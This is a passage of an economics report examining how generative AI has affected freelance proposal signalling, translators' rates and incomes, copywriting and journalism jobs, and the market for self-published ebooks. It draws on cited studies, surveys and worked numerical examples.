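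Galdin and Silbert fitted a model to the market before ChatGPT, then simulated what would happen if proposals revealed nothing about a freelancer's ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The average winning price fell by 5%. Able freelancers couldn't easily make up for this by charging less, because they tended to have higher costs, perhaps because they had better-paid alternatives. Those who were among both the most able and the most expensive lost 24% of their hires.

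These results describe an extreme case, since real proposals had kept some of their value in 2024. The simulation also leaves out any other effects AI may have had on the market. It does suggest that clients have little reason to solve the problem, because they hired weaker freelancers but paid less, and were about as well off as before.

### Why writing your own proposal doesn't help much

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same AI tool in web programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September 2023. Only freelancers on certain paid plans could use it, so the study could compare them with other freelancers. The study measured tailoring more simply, by how closely the important words in a proposal matched those in the job post.

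Access to the AI tool made proposals more tailored, especially for people who had written generic ones before. After its launch, the link between tailoring and an employer's decision to contact the applicant weakened by 52%, and the link with job offers disappeared. The link with being contacted weakened by 70% for proposals written with the tool and by 36% for the rest. Some freelancers who didn't use the tool may have used ChatGPT instead, but tailoring probably also helped less for those who still wrote every word themselves, because employers couldn't see who had used AI.

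Employers who had already hired on the site discounted tailoring more than new ones did. Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs filled or completed, or in the prices freelancers asked for and received. That contrasts with the 5% fall in Galdin and Silbert's simulation, but Cui and colleagues covered only the first five months after the launch, and employers still had other signals to use.

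### When AI makes experts easier to recognize

Even when AI makes pitches easy to write, they can still help buyers identify better workers. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) use a model to show that the effect depends on whom AI helps more. Buyers make more mistakes if AI brings weak applicants' pitches closer to those of experts, and fewer if it improves the experts' pitches much more, because the experts then stand out.

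In a 2023 experiment, 343 people wrote job applications or pitches for start-ups. Each wrote about one field they had worked in and one they hadn't, first without ChatGPT and then with the option of using it to revise. Another 801 people with hiring or investing experience in those fields estimated how likely each writer was to be an expert. They knew which texts the writers could have revised with ChatGPT.

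With ChatGPT, these estimates became 4% to 9% less accurate, depending on the measure. The effect is not very robust, since the simplest measure, the average squared error, hardly changed. Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped experts more than non-experts, and evaluators seem to have judged these writers more accurately as a result. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that people who know their field's English terms can guide the chatbot better, even if their general English is weak.

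### Lost signals or commoditization?

Strong workers can lose their advantage in either case. Under commoditization, the furniture firm doesn't care which translator it hires. When signals of quality disappear, it still wants the best translator but can't tell who that is.

Signals that AI can't write, such as ratings from past clients, offer one way to tell whether clients still care about quality. If they do, they should rely more on these signals as proposals become less informative. If the work has been commoditized and clients have stopped caring about quality, ratings should lose value too, and clients should become more sensitive to price.

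On Freelancer.com, the evidence points to lost signals:

- In coding jobs, a reputation score one standard deviation higher was worth as much as a price cut of about $28 before ChatGPT and about $46 in 2024.
- In the study of the AI tool, reputation came to matter 22% more for which applicants employers contacted, though not for whom they hired in the end.
- Neither study found that employers had become clearly more sensitive to price. In coding, the lowest bidder won 16% of the jobs that employers awarded, down from 24%, although there were also twice as many applicants per job.

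The increase in applicants may also explain some of the rise in the value of reputation. The site lists people with better reputations first, and a client with 63 applications instead of 29 may never reach the bottom of the list. Galdin and Silbert reduced this problem by counting only applications that the client had probably looked at.

On Upwork, by contrast, Siddiq and Zhang found that credentials and reputation also came to matter less, which fits commoditization better. The Freelancer.com studies are the better test of how clients choose, because they compare people who applied for the same job. But their data end in 2023 and 2024, while the changes on Upwork were largest in the year to March 2026. Clients may first have lost their means of recognizing good freelancers, then begun to care less about how good freelancers were as AI improved.

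A cleaner test would be to show clients finished work by several translators, with a reliable assessment of its quality. The problem would have been missing information if clients then paid more for the best work, and commoditization if they still chose the cheapest.

### Reputation, trials and regular clients

The simplest response for a good freelancer is to put more into a proposal than a chatbot would produce. Freelancers sent more than three quarters of the proposals written with the site's tool within a minute of clicking on it. When a freelancer spent about three minutes longer than they usually did, their chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, compared with an average chance of 0.44%. But Cui and colleagues point out that freelancers may spend more time on the jobs that suit them best, which they would be more likely to win anyway.

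Reputation is harder to fake, but it takes time to build. Of the people who applied for coding jobs after ChatGPT's release, 84% had never won a job on the site, up from 71% before. Even a very good newcomer has little to show except the proposal. Reputation is a crude substitute for the proposal even for established freelancers. Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything else employers could see about applicants, including their reputation, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Cowgill and colleagues add that online ratings may have become less informative over time because clients give high ratings too freely.

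Clients could also pay for better information. The evaluators in the 2023 experiment said they would pay 6% to 9% more for a background check or market research when the writer could use ChatGPT. The increase was only about $2 per pitch, and they didn't have to spend the money. In a follow-up survey, an interview was the most common preference among people who evaluated job applicants.

Galdin and Silbert suggest that employers could hire people for short periods and learn about their ability on the job. For a translator, this might mean a *paid trial* of one page. Suppose the furniture firm pays two translators $20 each for a sample and gives a German shopkeeper $30 to say which is better. If half of all translators are good, the chance of finding at least one who is good rises from 50% to 75%. A good translator is worth $300 more to the firm than a weaker one, so the trial has an expected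 gain of $75 and costs $70. It is hardly worth the trouble for one catalogue, but well worth it for a firm that needs ten.

A trial works even if the translators use AI, because the firm sees a sample of what it will get. A tailored proposal is only indirect evidence, and AI can improve it without improving the translation.

The same arithmetic favours translators with regular clients. A firm that already knows a translator is good doesn't need a signal for the next catalogue, so a stranger's chatbot-written proposal is less of a threat. The Freelancer.com studies can't show how much protection this gives, because more than 99.9% of applications in the coding data came from people who had never worked for that employer. Translators who live mainly on repeat orders may therefore have lost much less from the collapse of proposals as a signal than these results suggest.

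### Labels for human-made work

Good workers could also label their work as human-made. Some clients may value human work for its own sake, and others may take the label as a sign of care or skill, but in both cases they have to believe it. If clients would pay $50 more for a "human-made" catalogue, a translator who pastes the text into a chatbot has as much to gain from the label as one who doesn't. By Spence's logic, the label works only if false claims cost more than true ones, for example because someone checks the translator's drafts.

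Clients would find it hard to check for themselves whether work was made with AI. Cui and colleagues describe tools for detecting AI text as error-prone. They think employers may have recognized some proposals written with the site's tool, because tailoring lost more of its value in those proposals, but this evidence is indirect. US adults in Epoch AI's research did little better than chance at recognizing images from recent models.

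In the 2023 experiment, evaluators who were told that AI might have helped still rated the quality of pitches written with access to ChatGPT about 4% to 6% higher than the same writers' unaided ones. But they thought the writers no more likely to be experts, at 45% in both cases. Knowing that AI might have helped may have stopped them from giving the writers credit for the better text. The evaluators were judging applicants, not buying the text, so the result doesn't rule out a premium for human work in a market for novels or portraits.

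Even a trustworthy "human-made" label would not separate good workers from mediocre ones, because both can honestly use it. The label could raise the price of mediocre human work above the quality floor if clients care who made it, but a good translator would still need another way to show that their work is better.

Good workers can sometimes show buyers that they are better through their finished work. Cowgill and colleagues describe an informal test by the video journalist Cleo Abram, who made pictures with and without an image generator and had a trained artist do the same. About 3,000 people rated the results without knowing who had made them. AI improved the artist's pictures more than Abram's, because the artist could ask for specific techniques and refer to art history. The test involved only one artist and one beginner, but it suggests that an illustrator who uses AI may be able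 to show their skill in a portfolio. Clients can judge pictures directly, which the furniture firm can't do with a page of German.

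## What has happened to translators' work, rates and incomes?

Translators were competing with free software long before ChatGPT. Google Translate became available as an app in 2010, and from 2016 neural networks made machine translation much more fluent. Chatbots then improved it again. The quality of free translation has been rising for more than fifteen years, which makes translation the longest test so far of how a free substitute affects a profession.

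### What Google Translate did to translators' jobs

Free machine translation was poor at first. In 2010 the furniture firm could have used Google Translate to get the gist of a German customer's email, but hardly to write a page that would sell benches. Even so, translators seem to have lost work to it. Llanos-Paredes and Frey, two economic historians at Oxford University, compared 695 local labour markets in the United States and found that translator employment did worse where more people used Google Translate.

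The cause could also run the other way, since people in a town with few translators may use Google Translate because they can't find anyone to hire. The study therefore also used an *instrumental variable*, something that affects how much people use Google Translate but can't affect translators' jobs in any other way. As an invented example, suppose hills delayed fast mobile internet in one of two similar towns. If translators lost work first in the town that got fast internet first, a shortage of translators can't be the reason. The study also ran placebo tests, checking for an effect where there should be none. Both kinds of check supported the original result.

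People who used languages in other jobs were affected too. VoxEU's *Lost in translation* (2025), a column on the same research, reports that better machine translation reduced demand for foreign language skills in general, and for every language in the study, including Spanish, Chinese and German. The furniture firm's colleague who did German at school was never paid as a translator, but free translation still makes their German less useful to the firm.

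*Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?* examines Google's switch to neural networks, using data from one of the largest freelance platforms. The number of translation jobs there dropped considerably for languages that the new system could translate. The effect was larger for standardized jobs than for creative ones.

According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, the number of interpreters and translators employed in the US climbed steeply until about 2010, then grew very slowly. Their pay relative to the economy-wide average peaked at about the same time. In the last five years their number has fallen markedly, and their share of US employment is now almost 20% below its peak. Their typical pay is consistently below the average for the first time.

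If total employment grew by 5% over the same period, a 20% smaller share amounts to only 16% fewer jobs. But the figures may understate the decline for translators, because they also include interpreters, who work with speech. If half of the group were interpreters and their share had held steady, the translators' share would have fallen by almost 40%.

Pay and the number of translators fell together, which by Autor and Thompson's theory most likely means that clients are buying less human translation. The Financial Times also describes de-skilling, in which experienced translators refuse post-editing and less skilled people take it on. Many of the less skilled are freelancers, whom the US figures leave out, so de-skilling and falling demand could both be happening.

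Demand for freelancers has also dropped. New translation projects on major online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's release, according to the Online Labour Index, developed by the Oxford Internet Institute. Teutloff and colleagues found a smaller fall for Western European languages, but unlike the index figure, theirs subtracts the change in work unaffected by AI.

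### What post-editing does to hourly income

Many agencies now give freelancers post-editing instead of translation, and pay less per word for it because they expect it to go faster. If the rate falls by a share d, the translator has to work

1/(1 − d)

times as fast to earn the same per hour.

For *Lost in compensation* (2025), Girletti and Lefer surveyed freelancers in Belgium and Switzerland, mostly during 2024. Belgian agencies paid them an average of about €0.10 a word for translation and €0.06 for post-editing. At those rates, a translator who earns €30 an hour by translating 300 words would have to post-edit 500 words an hour to earn the same.

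Some agencies have cut rates further. Petr Čermoch, who translates TV subtitles from English to Czech, told the Financial Times that a big agency cut its offer from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it moved to post-editing. A translator of legal, financial and academic texts said agencies in her field had cut their per-word rates by about half. 翻訳個人事業主の仕事's *AIを使って安く大量に訳す。それが翻訳者の生き残る道なのでしょうか？* (2026), a post on a Japanese freelancer's blog, uses a 30% cut as its example.

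| Cut in the rate | Example | Speed needed to break even | Time left for an hour's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Japanese blog | 1.43 times | 42 minutes |
| 40% | Belgian agencies, on average | 1.67 times | 36 minutes |
| 50% | Agencies for legal, financial and academic texts | 2 times | 30 minutes |
| 70% | Subtitling agency | 3.33 times | 18 minutes |

The last column shows why translators struggle to make up for a deep rate cut. Suppose an hour of subtitling used to consist of 40 minutes of drafting and 20 minutes of checking. The machine now does all the drafting, but checking as thoroughly as before still takes 20 minutes. After a 70% rate cut, the translator has to finish the same work in 18 minutes to earn as much per hour, which is possible only by checking less.

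Checking a machine's draft may also take longer than checking your own. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese, told the Financial Times that a thorough check means reading the original and the machine's version side by side. He considers this two or three times harder than translating, for half the pay.

Pay per word also favours translators who check less. Suppose two translators each used to earn €30 an hour and now post-edit at half the old rate, so a text that once took an hour to translate pays €15. One checks it carefully in 36 minutes and earns €25 an hour. The other skims it in 20 minutes and earns €45 an hour. If the client can't read the language and the agency doesn't look closely, the careful translator has good reason to leave. This would fit the Financial Times' account of experienced translators refusing the work, and it could happen even if clients cared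 about quality.

Working faster also helps translators only if they can get more work. In the Japanese blog's example, a translator goes from 2,500 words a day to 5,000 while the rate falls by 30%, so daily income rises by 40%. The blogger points out that this assumes the translator can steadily get twice as much work. Other translators, agencies and clients can all use the same AI, so the extra speed gives nobody an advantage for long.

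Suppose the lower price leads clients to order 30% more words in total. If every translator works twice as fast, 65% of them can do all the work. Those who keep a full workload earn 40% more despite the lower rate, and the other 35% earn nothing. If all the translators share the work equally instead, each earns 9% less but works a shorter week.

Translators often get less than the stated rate. Translation software detects sentences that resemble earlier ones, and agencies pay less for them. In Girletti and Lefer's Belgian sample, agencies applied such discounts in 72% of per-word arrangements for translation and 81% of those for post-editing. If a fifth of the words in a post-editing job are unpaid but the translator still has to read them, a rate of €0.06 a word is effectively €0.048. To earn €30 an hour, the translator then has to get through 625 words an hour instead of 500.

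Most translators in both countries would rather charge for post-editing by the hour, so that the client pays for the extra time when the machine's draft is bad. Swiss freelancers who post-edit for direct clients mostly charge by the hour already. They get around 90 Swiss francs an hour, about the same as for revising a human translation. But an hourly rate doesn't protect a translator's income if AI reduces the number of hours. According to the Financial Times, more companies are starting to use machine translations without post-editing.

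### What surveys show about rates and incomes

In Belgium, Girletti and Lefer compared their results with a 2018 survey by the national translators' association. Agencies paid about €0.10 a word for translation in both surveys, while the average rate from direct clients fell from €0.13 to €0.12. If consumer prices rose by 20% over the period, the agency rate lost 17% of its purchasing power and the direct-client rate lost 23%.

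Even the agency figure may be too favourable, because it covers only translation. If an agency pays €0.10 a word for translation and €0.06 for post-editing, moving half of a translator's words to post-editing lowers the translator's average pay to €0.08 a word, although neither rate has changed.

Translators' incomes depend on how much work they get as well as on their rates. Penet, Walker and Lambert (2026), in *Love’s labour’s found?*, asked 216 freelancers in the UK about their earnings in October 2023. Adjusted to full-time hours, the median translator took in £32,812 a year and kept £28,125 after costs. Most of the translators (93%) had a degree, and the median UK salary was then £40,000 for graduates and £29,500 for people without a degree. About 57% of the translators were dissatisfied with their income and 27% were satisfied.

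These figures don't show that AI lowered translators' incomes, because there is no earlier survey to compare them with and translation may have paid badly before AI. When the translators explained their answers about income, only five explicitly mentioned technology. But 33 of the 71 negative explanations mentioned a declining market or less work, which machine translation may have caused. More than 80% of the translators said they had little or no power to negotiate higher rates.

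In 2024, freelancers in the European Language Industry Survey (ELIS), the largest regular survey of the industry in Europe, reported an overall decline in both work and prices for the first time. ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025) had answers from 654 freelancers, almost one in four of whom were considering giving up freelance work. By then, machine translation played a part in more than half of all professional translation. Girletti and Lefer also cite the survey's findings that 57% of freelancers said they earned enough from their work and that fewer than half saw it as a viable long-term career.

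Another survey found more positive results. In the European Language Council's 2024 survey of 600 people, most of them freelancers, about 70% said their rates had risen or stayed the same, and 35.5% reported less work. Some of the difference may come from the wording, because a translator who has charged €0.10 a word since 2018 would be counted in the 70% even though the money now buys less.

All of these samples are self-selected, since the surveys reached people mainly through professional associations and social media. Translators angry about AI may be more likely to respond, which would make things look worse than they are. ELIS Research also warns that its data reflect opinions and the mood of the market.

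Translators who have already left the profession don't respond, which has the opposite effect, much like the closed accounts missing from the Upwork data. The share of respondents who earn enough can then rise even if nobody's income has risen. Girletti and Lefer suspect something like this in ELIS, where the number of freelancers who took part fell by 29% between 2024 and 2025. The surveys are therefore better evidence of widespread pressure on translators than of its size.

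The next ELIS report came out in March 2026, according to the European Commission's knowledge centre for translation and interpretation (KCTI, 2026). *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026), which compares several surveys, notes that ELIS respondents again reported less work. The ELIS report also found some growth in entertainment, arts and culture. Bowker and Rodrigues surveyed translators in Quebec at the end of 2025. Of the 197 who answered a question about leaving the profession because of AI, 29% were thinking of doing so and another 18% were undecided.

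### Why growing companies don't mean growing incomes

Translation companies' revenue can rise while translators earn less. LocReport's *The 2026 Slator Index* (2026) summarizes a ranking by the industry analysts Slator. The participating companies' combined revenue grew by 8.2% to $10.3 billion, although almost 23% of the companies shrank.

Suppose an agency charges clients €0.15 a word for translation and pays translators €0.10. It then switches to post-editing, charging €0.11 and paying €0.06, and the lower price brings in 50% more words. The agency's revenue rises by 10%, while its payments to translators fall by 10%. It still keeps €0.05 a word, so it has 50% more left to cover its software and other costs. If translators work 67% faster when post-editing, their hourly pay is unchanged, but the agency needs 10% fewer hours from them.

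ELIS Research found that the downturn had hit small companies and freelancers hard, and cited other research that found large international companies were suffering less. Companies that specialize in interpreting and audiovisual work were reportedly thriving. Yet audiovisual work includes subtitling, and Čermoch's agency had cut its subtitling rate by 70%.

### Agencies and direct clients

None of these surveys ranks translators by the quality of their work. The type of client is one possible proxy for quality, because direct clients pay more than agencies. In Girletti and Lefer's survey, the difference was about €0.02 per word in Belgium. It was much larger in Switzerland, with averages of 0.26 francs per word from direct clients and 0.16 from Swiss agencies.

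The type of client is at best a rough guide to a translator's quality, because many Belgian freelancers work for both agencies and direct clients. Part of the higher rate from direct clients also pays for finding the client and managing the job, which an agency would otherwise do.

In Belgium, the gap between what direct clients and agencies pay translators seems to have narrowed slightly since 2018. Direct clients used to pay 30% more than agencies and now pay 20% more. But the averages are rounded to the nearest cent, so the rate from direct clients may have fallen by almost nothing or by almost two cents. The two surveys also had different respondents.

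Post-editing could reverse this result, because in Belgium it comes mostly from agencies. If half of a translator's agency work became post-editing, bringing the average agency rate to €0.08 a word, direct clients would pay 50% more than agencies. Agency translators would then have lost more than those with direct clients, even though standard translation rates show the opposite.

Girletti and Lefer's report on Belgium, *Survey on rates, pricing methods, and income satisfaction* (2025), found that only 21% of respondents who did post-editing for agencies were satisfied with the income from it, the lowest figure in the survey. Among Swiss freelancers, who work mainly for direct clients, 60% were satisfied with their overall income, compared with 38% of Belgian freelancers. However, the Swiss group was also more experienced, and the least successful Swiss freelancers may already have left the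 profession.

Many freelancers in ELIS wanted more direct clients, but few had managed to get them. The Japanese blogger suggests that translators could present themselves better, for instance by offering to help foreign companies reach Japanese customers instead of offering English-to-Japanese translation. A survey described in the post found that only 11% of translators mentioned a specialism when introducing themselves. In the Belgian report, 82% said they had one. The two surveys covered different people, but together they suggest that many translators don't mention a specialism that would help clients tell them apart.

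The blogger also discusses whether charging by the word turns translation into a commodity, since it invites clients to compare translators by price. Girletti and Lefer would like more translators to charge by the project, which almost none of their respondents did. But the freelancers were mostly content with their pricing method and unhappy with their rates, so a new method may not help much if clients still pay too little.

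### General, specialized and literary translation

The quality floor set by free AI output should hurt general translators more than legal or medical ones, because an error in a contract or a dosage leaflet can do serious harm. In the Google Translate study of freelancers, standardized work lost more jobs than creative work, which supports part of this. But standardized work isn't always general work. A contract full of stock phrases may be highly standardized, and the risk of harm protects the translator's work only if the client worries about mistakes.

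There is little evidence on pay. Girletti and Lefer leave the effect of specialization on income satisfaction to future research. In Quebec, translators asked about their specialisms most often answered "generalist", although they could choose several answers. These translators most commonly tried to protect their careers by specializing and getting further training.

That may work for the first translators who try it. But if many generalists move into law, they will compete with the legal translators already there. In the catalogue example, a newcomer's competition similarly lowered the best translator's price by more than the chatbot had. Law is already the most common specialism in Belgium, named by 32% of survey respondents.

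A few cases from China suggest that rates for good written translation have fallen too. Huxiu's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026) is based on interviews with four translators. One of them, Anna, founded a translation company in 2017, when high-end written work paid 350 to 500 yuan per 1,000 characters. Now 150 to 200 yuan is common, and some work pays less. The recent figure covers written translation generally, not just high-end work, so rates for comparable work may have fallen less. The pandemic and foreign companies' retreat from China also reduced demand.

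Some translators in the article still do better than that. One accepts only jobs that pay at least 250 yuan per 1,000 characters and earns 110,000 to 160,000 yuan a year from this side work, having built a personal following that attracts direct clients. The lowest-paying agencies offer 30 to 40 yuan per 1,000 characters. These are only anecdotes, but they fit a fall in rates at every level better than the elimination of only the lower tier, which would leave the best translators' rates unchanged.

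Literary translators were often badly paid to begin with, so their pay had less room to fall, although their work should be safer if creative work is harder for machines. In a 2018 study of Finnish translators that Girletti and Lefer describe, literary translators earned less than business and audiovisual translators, although they thought highly of their own status. German publishers have typically offered two to eight euros a page for post-editing books, about a quarter of the average pay for translating a page from scratch. By the break-even formula, a literary translator would have to post-edit about four times as fast as they translate to earn the same per hour.

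Subtitling also shows that creative work isn't necessarily safe. Čermoch's work includes translating dialogue and jokes, and post-editing took away the parts of the job he loved. An agency can cut the pay for creative work if it thinks viewers will accept a flatter version.

### Interpreting

Interpreters seem to have kept more of their work, especially where people talk face to face and mistakes or leaks could do serious damage. Anna's company now concentrates on medicine. It charges direct clients up to 8,000 yuan a day for high-end interpreting, compared with 3,500 yuan for a day's interpreting in 2017. Its annual revenue is 600,000 to 700,000 yuan, almost back to its pre-pandemic level.

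Cheaper interpreting has done worse, with AI subtitles replacing interpreters at many small and medium-sized events. Huxiu puts the overall loss of interpreting jobs at 20% or more. The lower tier of interpreting in China may therefore be closer to disappearing than the lower tier of written translation. Imperfect subtitles may be good enough for a small trade event, but a surgeon explaining a procedure needs an interpreter who can interrupt and ask what a word means.

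### Newcomers and veterans

Beginners used to learn on simple, low-paid texts, and AI now translates more and more of these. In China, beginners earn and learn so little from the cheap jobs that remain that those jobs no longer lead to better work. Clients want translators with years of experience, which newcomers can't get without clients.

Suppose a new translator's work scores 45 for quality, and each year of practice adds 5 points. If free AI translation scores 40, the beginner's work is slightly better from the first day. If it scores 60, the beginner needs three years of practice to match it, and until then nobody has a reason to pay for their work. Free AI translation at that level therefore shuts out people who would have become good translators as well as those who would have stayed mediocre.

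Among freelancers in the ELIS survey with less than two years' experience, the share who saw translation as a viable long-term career fell from 69% in 2024 to 41% in 2025. Some established translators have also become less willing to help train newcomers. In a Quebec survey, 48 respondents could supervise students on work placements. Because of AI, 13 of them were no longer willing to do so, 10 were less willing and 7 were more willing. Canada's Translation Bureau, the government's translation service and a major employer, plans to cut a quarter of its staff by 2030.

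Experienced translators have not necessarily done better than beginners. Qiao and colleagues found that, on a freelance platform, they lost a larger share of their jobs after ChatGPT's release than less experienced translators did. The Financial Times describes less experienced people taking over post-editing work that veterans refuse, whereas Huxiu describes beginners who can't enter the profession at all. Both accounts could be true if the work still open to beginners doesn't pay enough to live on or teach them enough to get better work.

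If so, the number of good translators will shrink as the current ones retire. Almost half of the translators in the Quebec survey had more than 20 years' experience, and only 2% had two years or less, although surveys of association members tend to miss beginners. A shortage could eventually raise the pay of the best translators, if AI hasn't reached their level by then.

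## What has happened to paid writing?

Free AI text affects writers differently depending on who buys their work. A furniture firm wants product descriptions that sell benches, so it can do without a copywriter if a chatbot's descriptions sell as many. A newspaper or a medical publisher pays largely for facts that someone has gathered and checked. Novelists sell to readers, who could in principle ask a chatbot for a novel. AI also lets other sellers publish many more books, which compete for the same readers' time.

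### Commercial copy

Job postings for writers fell by 27.9% between 2024 and 2025, according to a Bloomberry analysis reported in Aigazine's *AI Job Market Shock as Creative Roles Decline*. Bloomberry's *What impact is AI having on the job market?* reports a fall of only 8% across all jobs. US listings for in-house marketing jobs fell by 8.2% (Allwork.Space, 2026), about as much as postings in general, so a slump in marketing doesn't seem to explain the difference.

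AI is a likely cause, but these figures can't prove it. Postings for compliance specialists fell by 29.2%, slightly more than those for writers, and chatbots are a less obvious explanation for that fall. Liu and Webber's *AI Adoption and Firms’ Job-Posting Behavior* (2026) found no sign that US firms or industries that use more AI had cut their postings, but it covered total postings and could have missed a fall in one occupation. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) reports that US postings for creative professionals rose over six months. However, Adobe sells AI tools, and its figure covers creative work in general, so postings for writers may have fallen while others rose.

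*AI and the Writing Profession* (Bernoff, 2025) reports a survey of 1,190 writers and editors, including many content marketers, journalists and ghostwriters. Only 10% of those who worked for companies or larger agencies said their employer had laid off writers because of AI. That is compatible with a steep fall in postings, since a firm can also shrink its writing staff by not replacing people who leave.

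The 806 freelancers and small-agency workers had done worse. 45% said AI had reduced demand for their work, and 6% said it had increased demand. The table shows what they said about income. "Advanced" users use AI every day and for at least six kinds of task a week.

| Use of AI | AI reduced income | No change | AI raised income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Basic | 36% | 56% | 8% |
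| Occasional | 42% | 52% | 6% |
| None, or rare | 44% | 54% | 1% |
| All | 40% | 53% | 7% |

Even among advanced users, more writers had lost income than gained it. Across the whole survey, advanced users had a median income of $120,100 and nonusers $73,400, but this gap doesn't show that AI raised anyone's income. For example, content marketers were much more likely than journalists to be advanced users, and the two groups may have earned different amounts before AI.

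Bernoff didn't rank writers by quality, but the respondents were 51 years old on average and had a median income of $91,200, so few can have been beginners or writers of the cheapest copy. If 40% of the freelancers among them had lost income, the losses reached well beyond the bottom of the profession. But the survey went out through writers' associations, newsletters and other sponsors, so it has the same sampling problems as the surveys of translators. Gotham Ghostwriters (2026), the agency behind the survey, is repeating it and expects to publish the results early next year.

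Evidence on copywriters' rates outside the freelance platforms is mostly testimony. One content marketer in the survey called blogs "a lost cause". A ghostwriter said AI can now produce book proposals that used to cost $10,000. An executive speechwriter complained that clients often don't care how good the writing is, "just that it's done".

Writers who used AI thought it made them 31% more productive on average. By the break-even formula for post-editing, a writer who gained that much could accept a rate cut of about 24% and still earn as much per hour, if they found enough work to fill the time. Some clients and managers already expect more output. Among advanced users, 37% said they were expected to produce more in the same time, compared with 16% of nonusers.

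### Journalism and specialist writing

A newspaper still has to pay a reporter to get a councillor to admit where the money went, because a chatbot can't do that, but it may not have to pay anyone to turn a press release into a news item. In medical writing, the need to check AI output protects some of the work. A medical writer in Bernoff's survey uses AI daily but has to "meticulously check everything it produces".

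Journalists were more worried than content marketers, though by this reasoning they should have been less worried. Among journalists, 77% expected fewer opportunities for professional writers within five years, compared with 68% of content marketers and 59% of technical writers. The question was about writers in general, so a journalist might have been thinking of copywriters. Journalists also used AI less, and people who didn't use it were gloomier in every part of the survey. But journalists may be right to worry about their own jobs. If readers get a free summary of the news from a chatbot, a newspaper earns less from its reporting and can afford fewer reporters, even if AI can't do their work.

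These are all expectations. Bernoff broke down the freelancers' actual losses by use of AI rather than by profession, so the survey can't show whether specialists lost less than copywriters.

### More books, and worse ones on average

The evidence for books is much better. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) covers the ten million English-language ebooks released on Amazon between 2020 and 2025. New releases held steady at about 100,000 a month until mid-2022, then rose to more than 300,000 a month in late 2025. Travel books had nine times as many releases in their busiest month of 2025 as in their busiest month of 2022. Romance had three times as many, but literature and fiction had only 1.3 times as many.

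Reimers and Waldfogel measured the quality of about 331,000 randomly sampled books by counting how many reader ratings each had received. A book counts as better if more people rated it, whatever the reason, so a good cover or clever marketing helps as much as good prose. New books have had less time to collect ratings, so they counted each book's ratings in February 2026 and again in April. They used the increases to work out how quickly books of different ages collect ratings, and then to estimate how many each book would have six years after its release.

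They also ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books through a program that detects AI text. The share of new books with AI text was close to zero until the end of 2022, rose to 30% during 2023 and passed 60% during 2025. This fits the release figures. If people had kept writing 100,000 books a month without AI while the total rose to 300,000, the AI share would be 67%.

The average quality of books fell after 2022. Books with AI text received about 61% fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month, and their star ratings were lower too. Most of the gap comes from who uses AI. Newcomers used it far more than established authors, and the less successful established authors used it more than the successful ones. But AI books also did worse than other books by the same author. In 2023, they received about 35% fewer ratings, though this gap has since narrowed.

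A lower average can hide an improvement near the top. Suppose a category used to get 1,000 new books a month and now gets 3,000, most of them bad. The book that just makes the top 10% used to be the 100th best and is now the 300th best, so it is probably worse. But if the 3,000 include the original 1,000, the 100th best book can't be worse than before, and it will be better if a few of the added books are good enough to make the top 100.

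On Amazon, the 200 most popular new books in each category and month were no more popular than before. Lower-ranked books, such as the 700th, had more readers than books at the same rank used to have. Few of these books earn their authors much. In the January 2026 version of the paper, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that a typical book ranked 100th in its category and month sells 686 copies in five years, and one ranked 1,000th sells 57.

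The benefit of AI books to readers is small. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that they raised the total value of 2025's new releases to readers by about 7%. Their January estimate was much higher, at a quarter to a half, but they reached it by comparing time periods rather than by detecting which books contained AI.

### Can bad books crowd out good ones?

Most bad books never reach a good author's readers. One author in the January data had published 456 titles, which had received 37 ratings in total. A low price doesn't help such books much either, because reading takes time. If a reader values the eight hours it takes to read a novel at $24, a $5 novel costs them $29 in total and a free one costs $24, so the $5 novel has to be only slightly better to be worth buying.

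If enough AI novels are published, even a small share of good ones can fill much of a bestseller list. Suppose 2,000 AI novels come out in one genre in a month and one in 200 appeals to many readers. Those ten novels could take ten of the 25 places on a bestseller list, although the average AI novel is still terrible. Human authors can also lose readers on subscription services. If subscribers to Amazon's Kindle Unlimited read as much as before, but a fifth of what they read is now AI books, other authors have lost a fifth of their reading there.

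The flat result for the top 200 doesn't rule this out, because Reimers and Waldfogel measured popularity. If ten AI novels replaced ten others on the list and attracted as many readers, the result would still be flat. More reassuringly, they also found that the number of books without AI held steady, as did their ratings. In the newest version, retitled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, they add that authors who were active before chatbots now publish more books in total and about as many without AI. But an author can publish as many books as before and still earn less.

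*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a large publisher's daily sales figures for 14,419 self-published genre novels that came out on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. Chakrabarty and colleagues checked the full text of each novel for AI. Novels with more than 25% AI text made up 20% of the sample and earned 11% of the revenue. Those with no AI text made up 63% of the sample and earned 73% of the revenue, about twice as much per book as the first group. The AI share is lower than in the other study partly because this one left out books that hardly sold at all.

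The most successful AI novel sold about 80,000 copies in a year and earned $643,000 before Amazon's commission. Novels with more than 25% AI text made up almost none of the sample's sales in early 2023 and about 20% in the spring of 2026.

Chakrabarty and colleagues emphasize that the number of novels selling in a quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew only ninefold. This comparison exaggerates the crowding, because the sample contains no books from before 2023. Suppose 100 novels come out every quarter, and each earns $900 in its first quarter and $100 in every later one. In the sample's first quarter, the average novel earns $900. Three years later, 1,300 novels are on sale and the average is about $160, even if none of them involved AI.

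A fairer comparison uses only what each novel earned from pre-orders and its first three months on sale. Among novels with no AI text, those from 2025 earned less on average than those from 2023 in seven of eight genre groups. The exception was fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where AI text appeared latest and was least common, and where revenue per book rose by 35%. So the overall average didn't fall only because it now included weak AI novels.

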